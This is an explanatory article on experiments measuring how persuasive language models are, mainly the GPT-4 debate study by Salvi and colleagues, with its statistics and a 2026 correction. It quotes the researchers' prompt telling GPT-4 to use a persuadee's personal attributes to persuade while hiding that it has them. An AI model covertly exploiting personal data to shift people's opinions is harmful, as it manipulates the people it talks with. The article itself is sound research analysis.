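# How persuasive language models are when they know who they are arguing with, compared with human crowdworkers

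## What these experiments measure and where the question came from

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, and political campaigns, advertisers and health agencies spend heavily on it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write persuasive messages cheaply and argue back when a reader replies. People worry that the models argue better than humans do. They also worry that a model given some facts about its reader, such as age, political party and personality, can choose the argument most likely to work on that reader, and do the same for millions of others.

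Most experiments on how persuasive language models are, and whether personal information helps them persuade, date from 2022 or later. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to work from 2025, concludes that models have often matched human persuaders and sometimes beaten them, but that results on personal information are mixed. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes the most widely cited experiment, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 debated strangers, sometimes with six facts about its opponent in its instructions.

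### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers recruit several hundred or several thousand people and ask each of them how far they agree with a proposition. They then randomly assign each person to read either a persuasive message or something neutral, and ask everyone to rate the proposition again. Bai and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind in late 2022. Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes these experiments, in which 4,829 Americans rated their support for a policy before and after reading a short message. The comparison groups read a neutral text on an unrelated subject.

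Random assignment lets such a study show cause and effect. If people chose their own reading, those who picked an argument for a carbon tax might already have been warming to the tax. With random assignment, the groups differ on average only in what they read. People's opinions vary widely at the start, and adjusting for each person's first rating removes much of that noise from the result. A comparison group is still necessary because some people give a slightly different answer the second time, whatever they have read in between. Many researchers also preregister their experiments by publicly recording the design and analysis before collecting data, so that they cannot later choose whichever analysis looks best.

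How persuasive a model appears depends a lot on what the comparison group reads, if anything. Goldstein and colleagues, in a study that Noels and colleagues summarize, measured how many people agreed with the thesis of a propaganda article. About 24% agreed among people who had read no article, compared with 47.4% among readers of real propaganda by human authors and 46.4% among readers of articles that OpenAI's older model GPT-3 produced from a carefully edited prompt. GPT-3's articles therefore raised agreement by about 22 points over no article, but agreement was one point lower than with the human-written propaganda.

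Both figures are right, but they have different uses. The comparison with no message shows how much opinion a campaign could shift by sending the text, while the comparison with people shows what changes when a model replaces the human writer. Neither can replace the other, because a model may do much better than no message and still be worse than a person, or it may beat a weak human opponent while hardly changing anyone's opinion.

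Measuring the effect of tailoring requires another comparison, between a message adapted to its reader and a generic message from the same model. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) made this comparison and included a control group, but it had no messages written by people. The experiment can therefore show whether tailoring makes GPT-4 more persuasive, but not whether GPT-4 is more persuasive than people.

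### Who takes part

Most of the participants are crowdworkers, people who do short tasks for pay on platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. Salvi and colleagues paid their debaters $3.15 for a session with a median length of 16 minutes. Because some workers may click through without reading, researchers add questions to catch them. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the debate paper, describes one such check. When the team had Mechanical Turk workers rate possible debate topics, they included the question "Should people work twenty months per year?" and excluded anyone who didn't disagree.

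Crowdworkers often serve as both persuaders and persuadees, mostly because a live debate needs a second person as soon as the first is ready, and another worker waiting in the same queue is the easiest to find. Pairing two workers also yields a measurement for each of them. As a result, "as persuasive as a human" tends to mean as persuasive as an untrained person who has a few minutes to argue and whose pay depends on finishing the debate. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that the time limits may have held their human debaters back, and suggest also comparing models with competitive debaters and political campaigners.

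### Percentage points and odds ratios

Many of the experiments use a scale from 0 to 100 and report effects in percentage points. Suppose 1,000 people rate a sugar tax and average 50. Half of them read an argument for the tax and end up averaging 57. The other half read about something else and end up at 51. The effect is 6 percentage points, 57 minus 51, because one point of the rise would have happened without the argument. An average like this is silent on how the change was spread: perhaps everybody moved 6 points, or perhaps one person in ten moved 60 and the rest stayed put. (Researchers also use percentage points for the gap between two shares, as in the propaganda study, where one point means one more reader in a hundred agreeing.)

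Salvi and colleagues used a coarser scale, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". Averages are riskier on this scale because the step from 1 to 2 may not be as big as the step from 3 to 4. The researchers used odds instead, dividing the number of people who end above some point on the scale by the number who end at or below it.

Suppose 100 people debate a human and 40 finish at 4 or 5, in agreement with their opponent. The odds of agreement are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Another 100 people debate a model and 50 finish at 4 or 5, so the odds are 50 to 50, or 1. Dividing 1 by 0.67 gives an odds ratio of 1.5, which papers often print as "+50%". A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. A five-point scale can be split in four places, and Salvi and colleagues report a single ratio for all four.

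The "+50%" is an increase in the odds of agreement, so it doesn't mean that 50% more people agreed. In the example, 50 people agreed where 40 would have, which is 25% more people, or a rise of 10 percentage points. The same odds ratio adds fewer percentage points when agreement is rare. If only 5 people in 100 would have agreed after debating a human, an odds ratio of 1.5 raises that number to about 7.

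An experiment's results would differ slightly with different participants. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect. A P value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true effect were zero. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when P is below 0.05. An effect that doesn't meet this threshold may still be real. For example, an interval from −2 to +10 points is compatible with no effect, but also with a 6-point effect.

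### Whether targeting works at all

People argued about tailored persuasion before language models existed. The debate intensified after the 2016 US elections, when the public learned that the firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to aim messages at voters. Campaigners call the practice microtargeting, and it can help only if people respond differently to the same message. Suppose one advertisement moves young people by 4 points and old people by 1, and a second does the reverse. If the groups are the same size, sending each its own advertisement gains 4 points on average, compared with 2.5 for sending everyone the same one. Knowing who is who doesn't help if both advertisements move everybody by 2.5, or if the first works better for both groups, since the sender should then use it on everyone.

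Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, supplied some of the main evidence in favor of matching messages to personality. They placed Facebook advertisements that reached more than 3.7 million people, and inferred users' personalities from their Facebook likes (liking "Stargate" went with introversion, "Making People Laugh" with extraversion). In the largest of their three studies, for a beauty retailer, women who saw an advertisement that fit their personality had 1.54 times the odds of buying something compared with women who saw one that did not (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.90). They made about 15 purchases for every 100,000 women reached, compared with about 10 in the other group, though clicks did not differ.

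The 1.54 figure comes from comparing matched advertisements with mismatched ones, and a mismatched advertisement may well do worse than an ordinary one. Only the third study, which advertised a puzzle game to a mostly introverted audience, compared a tailored advertisement with the company's standard text. The gain was smaller, with an odds ratio of 1.15 for installing the game. The tailored text may simply have been the better text, though Matz and colleagues report evidence that this does not fully explain the gain.

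Political scientists, by contrast, were finding small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), showed 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign to 34,000 people in 59 experiments, with a car insurance commercial as the placebo. The advertisements moved opinion of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people inside and outside the battleground states.

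Coppock and colleagues also explain why others might have seen large differences where few exist. They tested 1,000 or 2,000 people per week, few enough that some weekly results came out large by chance. If journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen four striking ones and looked for reasons why those advertisements had worked or backfired in those weeks.

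One of four formal tests for variation in effects clearly found it (P = 0.0002, for opinion of the candidates broken down by party and type of state). The *Errata* on Coppock's website lists eight wrong numbers in the paper, none of which changes a conclusion. One is the P value for another of these tests, which should have been 0.096, not 0.96. With that correction, the P values for the other three tests are between 0.07 and 0.10, just short of significance. It seems fairer to conclude that responses vary a little than that they do not vary, and the authors do not claim complete uniformity.

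The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Matz and colleagues advertised cosmetics and games and grouped people by personality, whereas Coppock and colleagues tested messages about presidential candidates and grouped people by party and state. Still, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) points out in *Does Microtargeting Work?* that small, uniform effects are hard to reconcile with the claim that targeted campaigns swing elections.

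Tappin and colleagues measured the potential gains from targeting in a 2023 paper, which MIT News describes in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They first tested video advertisements for two policies, a citizenship bill and universal basic income, on more than 23,000 people, and used the results to train a program that predicts which advertisement suits whom. They then tested the program's choices on about 5,000 other people. Choosing by a single attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. The 70% is relative, so if the best single advertisement moved opinion by 3 points, the targeted choice would move it by about 5. Using up to four attributes added nothing, and the advantage differed considerably between the two policies and shrank in a second experiment.

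All of these researchers matched people to a small set of prewritten advertisements. Writing a new message for each reader cost too much to do on a large scale, but language models remove that limit.

### GPT-3 against ordinary writers

Researchers first asked whether the models' text persuades anybody, and by 2023 several teams had an answer for GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5. Bai and colleagues found the models' messages about as persuasive as messages from lay people on policies that included a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. Robb Willer, one of the researchers, told Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, that the result held quite consistently across policies. Palmer and Spirling got similar results on divisive partisan issues in the United States, where the models' arguments were also easier to read and more positive in tone.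 Salvi and colleagues took these findings, together with the propaganda study by Goldstein and colleagues, to mean that GPT-3 was as persuasive as crowdworkers and nearly as persuasive as professional propagandists.

These results come from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are several generations behind current models. In these tests, the models wrote single messages that readers could not reply to. The models' parity with crowdworkers is best treated as the starting point for later models.

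The early studies left open whether models are more persuasive than people and whether personal information about the other person makes them more persuasive. The first question requires comparing a model with a human persuader under the same conditions, and the second requires comparing the same model with and without the information. Results from an experiment that includes all of these groups can still be misread. Suppose a model with personal information beats human debaters by 6 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 11), and the same model without it beats them by 4 (−1 to 9). The information accounts for only 2 of the 6 points, and the intervals are too wide to distinguish that difference from zero, even though only the first result is statistically significant.

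## How the GPT-4 debate experiment was run

Salvi and colleagues made both comparisons in one experiment. Some participants debated another participant and others debated GPT-4, and in half of the debates the persuader received their opponent's answers to a short survey. This gave four kinds of debate: human against human, human against GPT-4, and a tailored version of each. The researchers ran all four on three groups of topics, which gave 12 conditions, and held 50 debates in each. There was no control group that rated a proposition twice without debating it, so the results show only how the persuaders compare with one another.

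### From the survey to the second rating

The researchers recruited adults living in the United States through Prolific between December 2023 and April 2024, because most of the debate topics concerned American issues. Participants used a website the team had built on Empirica, software for live experiments with several people at once. They completed a survey about their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. In tailored debates, the persuader received the opponent's six answers, but no personality scores or record of the opponent's existing views on the topic.

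Every five minutes, the software randomly assigned everyone who had finished the survey to a condition and matched them with an opponent. It also drew a proposition for each pair, such as "Should students have to wear school uniforms?", and randomly assigned one debater to argue for it (PRO) and the other against it (CON).

The two debaters then went through four timed stages. In the first, which lasted one minute, participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 and reported how much they had thought about it before. They did not yet know which side they would argue, so their assigned side could not influence this rating. They then had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to rebut their opponent's opening, and three to answer the opponent's rebuttal or restate their case. Competitive student debates follow a longer version of the same format.

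Persuadees had to argue too, unlike people who read a static message. Participants wrote their own opening before they saw their opponent's, and in the 2024 preprint Salvi and colleagues suspect that doing so made some people more convinced of their assigned side. A persuader therefore had to overcome both the persuadee's original opinion and the case the persuadee had just written.

After the debate, participants rated the same proposition again and guessed whether their opponent had been a human or an AI. The researchers revealed the answer only after both steps. They had told participants from the start that the goal was to be as persuasive as possible, not to spot a machine.

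### How 60 topics became 30

The team collected 60 candidate topics from a dataset of online debates, a list of practice topics for student debaters, and ProCon.org. They wanted propositions that anybody could argue from either side without looking anything up. They left out the future of the Senate filibuster because it was too technical, and whether humans are the main cause of climate change because arguing it well takes data.

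In November 2023, 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States rated the candidates, with 20 workers rating each one. On scales from 1 to 5, they gave their agreement with the proposition, their knowledge of the subject and how easy it would be to debate. The researchers used the agreement scores to calculate two numbers for each topic:

unanimity = | number who agreed − number who disagreed |

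strength = average of | 3 − agreement score |

If 14 workers agree, 4 disagree and 2 choose the neutral 3, unanimity is 14 − 4 = 10. Strength runs from 0, when everybody picks 3, to 2, when everybody picks 1 or 5. If half the workers pick 1 and half pick 5, strength is 2 and unanimity is 0.

The researchers dropped the 10 most unanimous topics, then the 20 that the workers had found hardest to debate. They sorted the remaining 30 by strength of opinion into three groups of ten. "Should the penny stay in circulation?" was in the low-strength group, "Should animals be used for scientific research?" was in the middle group, and a question about race in college admissions was in the high-strength group.

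The strength groups are an unreliable measure of how strongly people hold their opinions. Abortion and the death penalty are both in the low-strength group, while school uniforms are in the high-strength one, which seems inconsistent with American politics. Each topic received only twenty ratings, so chance could easily have affected its placement. In the preprint, Salvi and colleagues report that the groups correlated very poorly with how strongly the debaters felt about their topics. A result for "high-strength topics" therefore applies to ten particular propositions, and not necessarily to strongly held opinions.

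### The instructions to GPT-4

The researchers used gpt-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and gave it new instructions at each stage, which the preprint reproduces in full. For the opening, they told GPT-4 to pretend to be in an online debate, named the topic and explained that its side had been assigned at random. They told it to write only one or two sentences, get straight to the point, skip greetings such as "Ladies and gentlemen" and not address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. For the rebuttal they pasted in the opponent's opening, and for the conclusion they pasted in the opponent's rebuttal. The same length limit applied at each stage, so GPT-4 was meant to write three to six sentences in the whole debate.

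In tailored debates, the researchers added one paragraph to the opening instructions. It listed the persuadee's six survey answers, with "(important!)" next to political orientation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to "astutely use this information to craft arguments that are more likely to persuade" its opponent, but never to mention any of the characteristics or reveal that it had them. Any tailoring therefore had to come from the choice of argument, not from phrases like "as a Republican, you". With a conservative persuadee, for instance, a case for a basic income might emphasize cutting bureaucracy instead of reducing inequality.

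The added paragraph changed more than the information available to GPT-4. Without it, the instructions ask for an opening, a rebuttal and a closing argument, but never mention persuading the opponent. With it, GPT-4 has both the six facts and an explicit instruction to convince this particular person. If tailored GPT-4 does better than generic GPT-4, some of the gain could come from the instruction and not from the facts. Putting the same request to persuade into both versions would have separated the two. (Human debaters had that request in every condition, since the researchers asked all of them to be as persuasive as possible.)

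### The human debaters

Each participant earned $3.15, or about $11.80 an hour for a session of median length. (The preprint gives the payment as £2.50 and the published paper as €2.50, but only pounds match the dollar figure.) Salvi and colleagues limited each person to one debate to keep differences in skill small. The limit also meant that nobody could learn from a first attempt.

Because the software assigned sides at random, many people had to defend a position they did not hold. The researchers needed random sides to match people in real time and still identify cause and effect, but they acknowledge that insincere arguments may be weaker. They added the persuader's own initial opinion to the statistical model and found that it made no significant difference (P = 0.22). This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a modest handicap from arguing insincerely.

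In a tailored debate between two people, only one of them saw the other's survey answers. That person had the same four minutes for the opening as everyone else, but had to use them to read the answers, work out which arguments might appeal to the opponent, and write. The condition therefore measures how well untrained people can use a stranger's profile in a hurry, and a campaign's staff could do much better with an afternoon.

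To keep human opponents from taking their arguments from a chatbot, the researchers banned AI tools, warned participants that they would exclude anyone who used them, and reviewed every debate by hand. They threw out 20 debates for signs of AI use or plagiarism, such as implausibly fast writing, prose in ChatGPT's standard style, or matches in a plagiarism checker. They threw out another 13 because someone had left the text empty, written nonsense or only a few words, or failed to finish. New participants replaced those excluded, so the final 600 debates do not include these 33.

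The researchers did not blind themselves during data collection or analysis, so anyone reviewing a debate could know which condition it belonged to. Reviewers could also misjudge whether a paragraph sounded like ChatGPT. They may have kept some AI-assisted arguments and excluded some fluent human ones, although with so few exclusions neither error is likely to have changed the results much.

### From 900 people to 750 opinions

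Each kind of debate took place 150 times, five times on each of the 30 propositions. The 600 debates involved 900 people because half were between two people and half were between one person and GPT-4.

| Kind of debate | Debates | People | Opinions analyzed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human against human | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| Human against human, tailored | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| Human against GPT-4 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
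| Human against GPT-4, tailored | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 600 | 900 | 750 |

In a plain debate between two people, each argues with someone who knows nothing about them, so the analysis includes both people's changes of opinion. In a tailored debate between two people, only one receives the other's profile. The analysis includes the person whose opponent has their profile, since they are in the same position as someone facing tailored GPT-4. Salvi and colleagues left out the 150 opinions of the people who received a profile, because their opponents had no profile of them, unlike in the tailored condition, and they had a profile to study, unlike in the plain one. The paper's abstract gives 900, the number of participants, beside its main result, but the estimate is based on 750 opinions.

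Two opinions from the same debate are not independent. If both debaters argue lazily, for example, neither is likely to change their mind. Treating them as unrelated people would make the results look more precise than they are, so the researchers used standard errors that allow for similarity within a debate.

The participants were split almost evenly between men and women but were fairly young. About 34% were between 25 and 34, and fewer than 5% were 65 or older. The team did not calculate in advance how many people they would need to detect an effect, and chose numbers similar to those in earlier studies. The sample size matters most for the comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal attributes, which has 150 opinions in each group. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew their claim of a significant difference between these two groups and cited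 limited statistical power as the likely reason for not finding one.

The researchers also departed from the plan they preregistered on December 18, 2023. It specified nine conditions: human opponents, GPT-4 and tailored GPT-4, each with three groups of topics. Tailored human debates were optional, to be run on some of the topics if resources allowed. The team ended up running them on all the topics, with as many debates as in the other conditions, and described the experiment as a 12-condition design. When the preprint came out in March 2024, with results from 820 people, 110 of the 150 tailored human debates were complete, so the team had analyzed part of this condition before finishing it. The main comparison, between tailored GPT-4 and ordinary human opponents, was in the original plan, and Salvi and colleagues report that the nine-condition analysis gives consistent results.

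### Scoring a change of opinion

The ratings measure agreement with the proposition, but persuasion here means moving toward the opponent's side, which may be for the proposition or against it. The researchers therefore converted each rating, A, into a score for agreement with the opponent:

score = 6 − A if the persuadee argued PRO

score = A if the persuadee argued CON

Suppose a woman has to argue for school uniforms. She rates the proposition 4 before the debate and 2 after it. Her opponent argued against uniforms, so her score goes from 6 − 4 = 2 to 6 − 2 = 4, a move of two points toward the opponent. If she had argued against uniforms and given the same two ratings, her score would have gone from 4 to 2, a move away from an opponent who wanted uniforms. The conversion assumes that agreeing with a proposition at 4 is the same as agreeing with its opposite at 2, with the neutral 3 in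 the middle. (In the 2025 version of the paper, the explanation of this step compared the second score with itself in several places. The correction of September 2026 fixed the misprint.)

Because sides were assigned at random, a participant could already agree with her opponent before the debate. If the woman had disliked uniforms and rated them 1, her score would have started at 5, the maximum, and her opponent could not have raised it. An analysis therefore has to account for each person's starting score.

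### The statistical model

Salvi and colleagues did this with a partial proportional odds model. It estimates the odds that a persuadee finishes above each of the scale's four cut-offs (between 1 and 2, between 2 and 3, and so on). In simplified notation, with a standing for 1, 2, 3 or 4:

log [ P(after > a) / P(after ≤ a) ] = T − c(a) − b(a) × before

"Before" and "after" are the persuadee's two scores. The constant c(a) is larger when few people finish above the cut-off, and b(a) adjusts for the starting score. T is the effect of the debate type. It is zero for plain human debates, the reference group, and has a separate value for each of the other three types. The odds ratio is e (about 2.718) to the power T, so a T of 0.405 gives a ratio of 1.5, or "+50%".

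The model assumes that T is the same at all four cut-offs. For example, of 100 people with the same starting score who debate a human, 80 might finish above 1, 50 above 2, 30 above 3 and 10 above 4. If another kind of debate has an odds ratio of 1.5, the model predicts that about 86, 60, 39 and 14 people would finish above those scores. In this example, a 50% increase in the odds raises the average final score from 2.7 to about 3.0 on a five-point scale.

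The model is called "partial" because it lets the effect of the starting score differ from one cut-off to the next, while holding the effect of the kind of debate constant. A simpler model would hold both constant, but Salvi and colleagues tested that assumption in the preprint, and the data clearly violated it for the starting score. They found no significant violation for the kind of debate, although the tailored human condition came close (P = 0.06). A single odds ratio for each condition is therefore reasonable, but it could obscure cases where a persuader wins over doubters without moving anyone who is firmly opposed.

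The steps on a five-point scale may be unequal, so comparing average changes could mislead, though it would have been much easier to explain. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) note that "completely disagree" and "moderately disagree" may feel almost identical to a respondent, while going from "moderately disagree" to "moderately agree" means changing sides. Averaging treats both as one-point changes. Answers also tend to pile up at the ends of the scale, and they vary more in some groups than in others. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) showed that averaging can produce effects that do not exist, miss ones that do, and put two groups in the wrong order. They also found that every article analyzing such ratings in three leading psychology journals had treated them as ordinary numbers.

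The debate study uses the alternative that Bürkner and Vuorre describe, which treats each rating as a rough reading of an opinion that varies continuously. A respondent whose opinion falls below a first threshold answers 1, one whose opinion falls between the first and second thresholds answers 2, and so on. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so they can be unevenly spaced. Salvi and colleagues also ran an ordinary linear regression on the changes in score because its results are easier to picture, but they regard it as less appropriate for these data.

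## What the debate experiment found, and the 2026 correction

GPT-4 clearly beat the human debaters only when it had its opponent's survey answers. Salvi and colleagues estimate that the odds of participants ending up in closer agreement with their opponent were 81.2% higher in those debates than in debates between two people without such information. Without the survey answers, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than in the same human debates, but that difference could easily be chance. People who received a profile of their opponent did slightly worse than those who didn't, which could also easily be chance.

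| Comparison | Change in odds | 95% CI | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored GPT-4 against plain human debates | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | < 0.01 |
| Generic GPT-4 against plain human debates | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Tailored humans against plain human debates | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |
| Tailored GPT-4 against generic GPT-4, as corrected | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% | 0.07 |

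The interval in the second row is too wide to support Salvi and colleagues' description of generic GPT-4 as "on par" with people. Generic GPT-4 could be somewhat less persuasive than a crowdworker, or almost as persuasive as tailored GPT-4 appeared to be.

### Where "64.4% of the time" comes from

The abstract also states that tailored GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time, in pairs where the two were not equally persuasive. This is the odds ratio in another form:

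1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

To see why, we can compare two people with the same starting score, one who debated tailored GPT-4 and one who debated a human. For a chosen cut-off, a is the first person's probability of finishing above it (for example, at 4 or 5), and b is the second person's.

only GPT-4's opponent finishes above = a × (1 − b)

only the human's opponent finishes above = b × (1 − a)

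Dividing the first line by the second gives the odds ratio, 1.812. So when exactly one of the two people finishes above the cut-off, that person is GPT-4's opponent 64.4% of the time.

The calculation leaves out ties, the pairs in which both people finish above the cut-off or neither does. If 30 in 100 people finish at 4 or 5 after debating a human, an odds ratio of 1.812 implies that about 44 in 100 do after debating GPT-4. In 31% of pairs, only GPT-4's opponent then finishes at 4 or 5, and in 17% only the human's opponent does. The rest, more than half, are ties. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, GPT-4's share of wins falls from 64% to about 57%.

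Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare pairs of patients. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* describes a trial in which treated patients had 1.48 wins for every loss when the analysis ignored ties, and 1.28 when it split them between the two groups.

Accounts of the debate experiment soon left out the condition about ties. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* reports that GPT-4 was more persuasive "64% of the time". Francesco Salvi used almost the same words in an interview with Dolan (2025), in *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*, and called the result "a landslide". The advantage is sizable, but GPT-4 did not win 64% of its debates. No participant debated both a human and GPT-4, so the comparison is between different people.

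### Most debates pushed people away from their opponents

An odds ratio of 1.812 could mean that people moved toward GPT-4's position or only that they moved away from it less. Salvi and colleagues' 2024 preprint also gives the average changes on the five-point scale, which show the direction. People who debated tailored GPT-4 moved an average of 0.14 points toward its position. After plain debates between two people, persuadees had moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent, toward the side they had been arguing. The average moves for generic GPT-4 and tailored humans were also away from the opponent.

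The difference between the two averages is 0.36 points, the same as the advantage that Salvi and colleagues later estimated with linear regression (95% CI 0.12 to 0.60). More than half of this advantage comes from tailored GPT-4's opponents not moving away from its side, as the human debaters' opponents did on average. Individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.18 points, so the 95% interval around the average change of 0.14 for tailored GPT-4's opponents runs from roughly −0.05 to +0.33. Tailored GPT-4 therefore did better than the human debaters, but it is uncertain whether it moved its own opponents toward its side.

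Besides the effect of participants writing their own case first, Salvi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became more entrenched after expressing an opinion or meeting disagreement. The experiment had no group that wrote arguments and never received a reply, which would have shown how far people persuaded themselves, so the results can't be used to distinguish an opponent who persuaded people from one who only limited how entrenched they became.

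### The correction of September 2026

On September 3, 2026, Salvi and colleagues corrected the comparison between tailored and generic GPT-4. The 2025 article had reported this difference as significant at P = 0.04, the same value given in the March 2024 preprint. They traced that value to a calculation error. When they reran the analysis with generic GPT-4 correctly set as the reference group, P was 0.0678, above the 0.05 threshold for significance.

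The corrected text also gives the size of the difference, +48.7%, which the original passage left out. Anyone could have worked it out from the earlier results. Both versions of GPT-4 have an odds ratio relative to the same human debates, so dividing one by the other cancels the humans:

1.812 / 1.219 = 1.486

This matches +48.7% apart from rounding. The confidence interval is more informative, though it can't be calculated from the division. It runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so tailoring may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the odds.

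Salvi and colleagues withdrew the statement that tailored GPT-4 strongly outperforms generic GPT-4. They now write that they "cannot conclusively establish from this comparison alone" that personal information gives GPT-4 an additional advantage, and they name limited statistical power as the likely reason. In the Discussion, they had called the effect of personalization "particularly remarkable". They still call it remarkable, but they now advise caution about crediting personalization with an advantage that may come from GPT-4's general persuasiveness.

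The correction keeps the main result of +81.2%, the conclusion that tailored GPT-4 strongly outperforms people, and the claim that GPT-4 uses personal information more effectively than people do. It does not mention a passage in the original Discussion about why tailored GPT-4 was "significantly more effective" than generic GPT-4, although that passage assumes the result the correction withdrew.

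A p-value of 0.07 is only slightly weaker evidence than one of 0.04. The experiment's best single estimate is still that tailoring helped by a fair amount. The correction doesn't prove that tailoring is ineffective, but the experiment can no longer be cited as having shown that it works.

### Why the comparisons with humans do not settle it

Tailored GPT-4 beat people significantly and generic GPT-4 did not, but this pattern does not establish the withdrawn conclusion that the personal information made the difference. Dolan draws much the same inference from it, writing that GPT-4 was "uniquely good" at using personal traits.

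Gelman (2005), in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, shows what is wrong with this inference. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.) The first result is significant, with P at about 0.01, and the second is nowhere near. The difference between them is 15, but its standard error combines the uncertainty of both:

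√(10² + 10²) = 14.1

A difference of 15 with a standard error of 14.1 could easily be chance. In a later post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman makes the same point about P values of 0.005 and 0.2, which most readers would take as strong evidence and no evidence. The debate experiment's first two P values (P < 0.01 and P = 0.30) are similar to these.

This mistake is common enough to appear in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites a review of 520 neuroscience articles, in which about half of those with a suitable design made it. Salvi and colleagues did run the direct comparison that the question requires, but calculated it incorrectly. The correct calculation gives an uncertain answer.

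### How large an effect the experiment could detect

An experiment's power is the probability that it will produce a significant result if a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. The corrected interval contains enough information to work out what this experiment could have detected. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction on the logarithmic scale, so the standard error is:

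(log 2.276 − log 0.971) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.217

For 80% power, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero, as Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). An estimate needs to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the true effect has to be a further 0.84 above that so that four estimates in five get there. Here that means:

2.8 × 0.217 = 0.61, and e^0.61 = 1.84

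With 150 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a benefit from tailoring only if tailoring raised the odds by at least about 84%. That is slightly more than tailored GPT-4's entire advantage over the human debaters. If the true benefit were the estimated 48.7%, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result less than half the time.

Smaller benefits could still matter to a campaign that contacts millions of people. Suppose half of the people who debate generic GPT-4 finish in agreement with it. An 84% increase in the odds would raise that share to 65%, and a 10% increase would raise it to about 52%. Detecting the 10% increase with 80% power would require a standard error of 0.095 / 2.8 = 0.034, less than a sixth of the experiment's. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, this would take about 40 times as many people, or roughly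 6,000 in each group. Researchers have since run conversational experiments on that scale, including the three in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which had 76,977 participants in total.

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. With a standard error of 0.217, an estimated increase in the odds must be about 53% or more to have a P value below 0.05. If tailoring really raised the odds by 10%, an experiment this small would usually miss the effect, and any significant increase it did find would exaggerate the benefit at least fivefold.

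### Does GPT-4 use personal information better than people?

The claim that Salvi and colleagues kept about GPT-4's use of personal information requires GPT-4 to gain more from a profile than people do. Statisticians call this difference between two differences an interaction. Having a profile multiplied GPT-4's odds by 1.487 and people's odds by 0.843, a ratio of 1.76.

The article's main text reports no test of this ratio, and the regression tables in the preprint have no term for it. The published intervals allow a rough test. They imply a standard error of about 0.29 on the log scale, larger than before because the estimate now includes chance variation from all four groups. This gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 1 (no difference) to a little over 3. The P value is close to 0.05, but the calculation is too rough to tell whether a proper test would put it above or below that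 threshold.

Part of that ratio comes from people doing worse with a profile than without one, perhaps because reading it left them less time to write. GPT-4's gain may also come partly from the request to persuade that accompanied its profile. Even a clearly significant interaction would therefore be hard to interpret. The claim that GPT-4 with a profile beat people with a profile is much safer. Its odds were more than twice as high (1.812 / 0.843 = 2.15), and the same rough method gives an interval well above 1. But that comparison includes whatever advantage GPT-4 has without any personal information.

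The researchers have offered two plausible explanations for the difference, though the difference itself is not yet well established. Salvi told Dolan that most people don't know how to tailor an argument "on the fly". Robert West, also on the team, suggests in EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion* that models have an advantage because they have learned from millions of online discussions. Outside experts also accepted the difference. In Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025), the computer scientist David Losada took the results to suggest that GPT-4 can use personal information to become more persuasive. That was a fair reading of the article as it stood in May 2025.

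### Topics and people

When Salvi and colleagues analyzed the topics by strength, tailored GPT-4's advantage over plain human debates was significant for the low-strength and medium-strength topics but not for the high-strength ones, where it was +64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1% (P = 0.14). Dolan takes this to mean that GPT-4 was less effective on polarizing subjects, in line with earlier findings that strong views are hard to change.

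The numbers are weak evidence for that. The estimate of 64% is not far below the overall 81%, and each group contains only a third of the opinions. Even if the true advantage were 81% for every topic, an analysis of one group would give a significant result less than half the time. In the nine-condition analysis, Salvi and colleagues report a significant effect "across all topic clusters".

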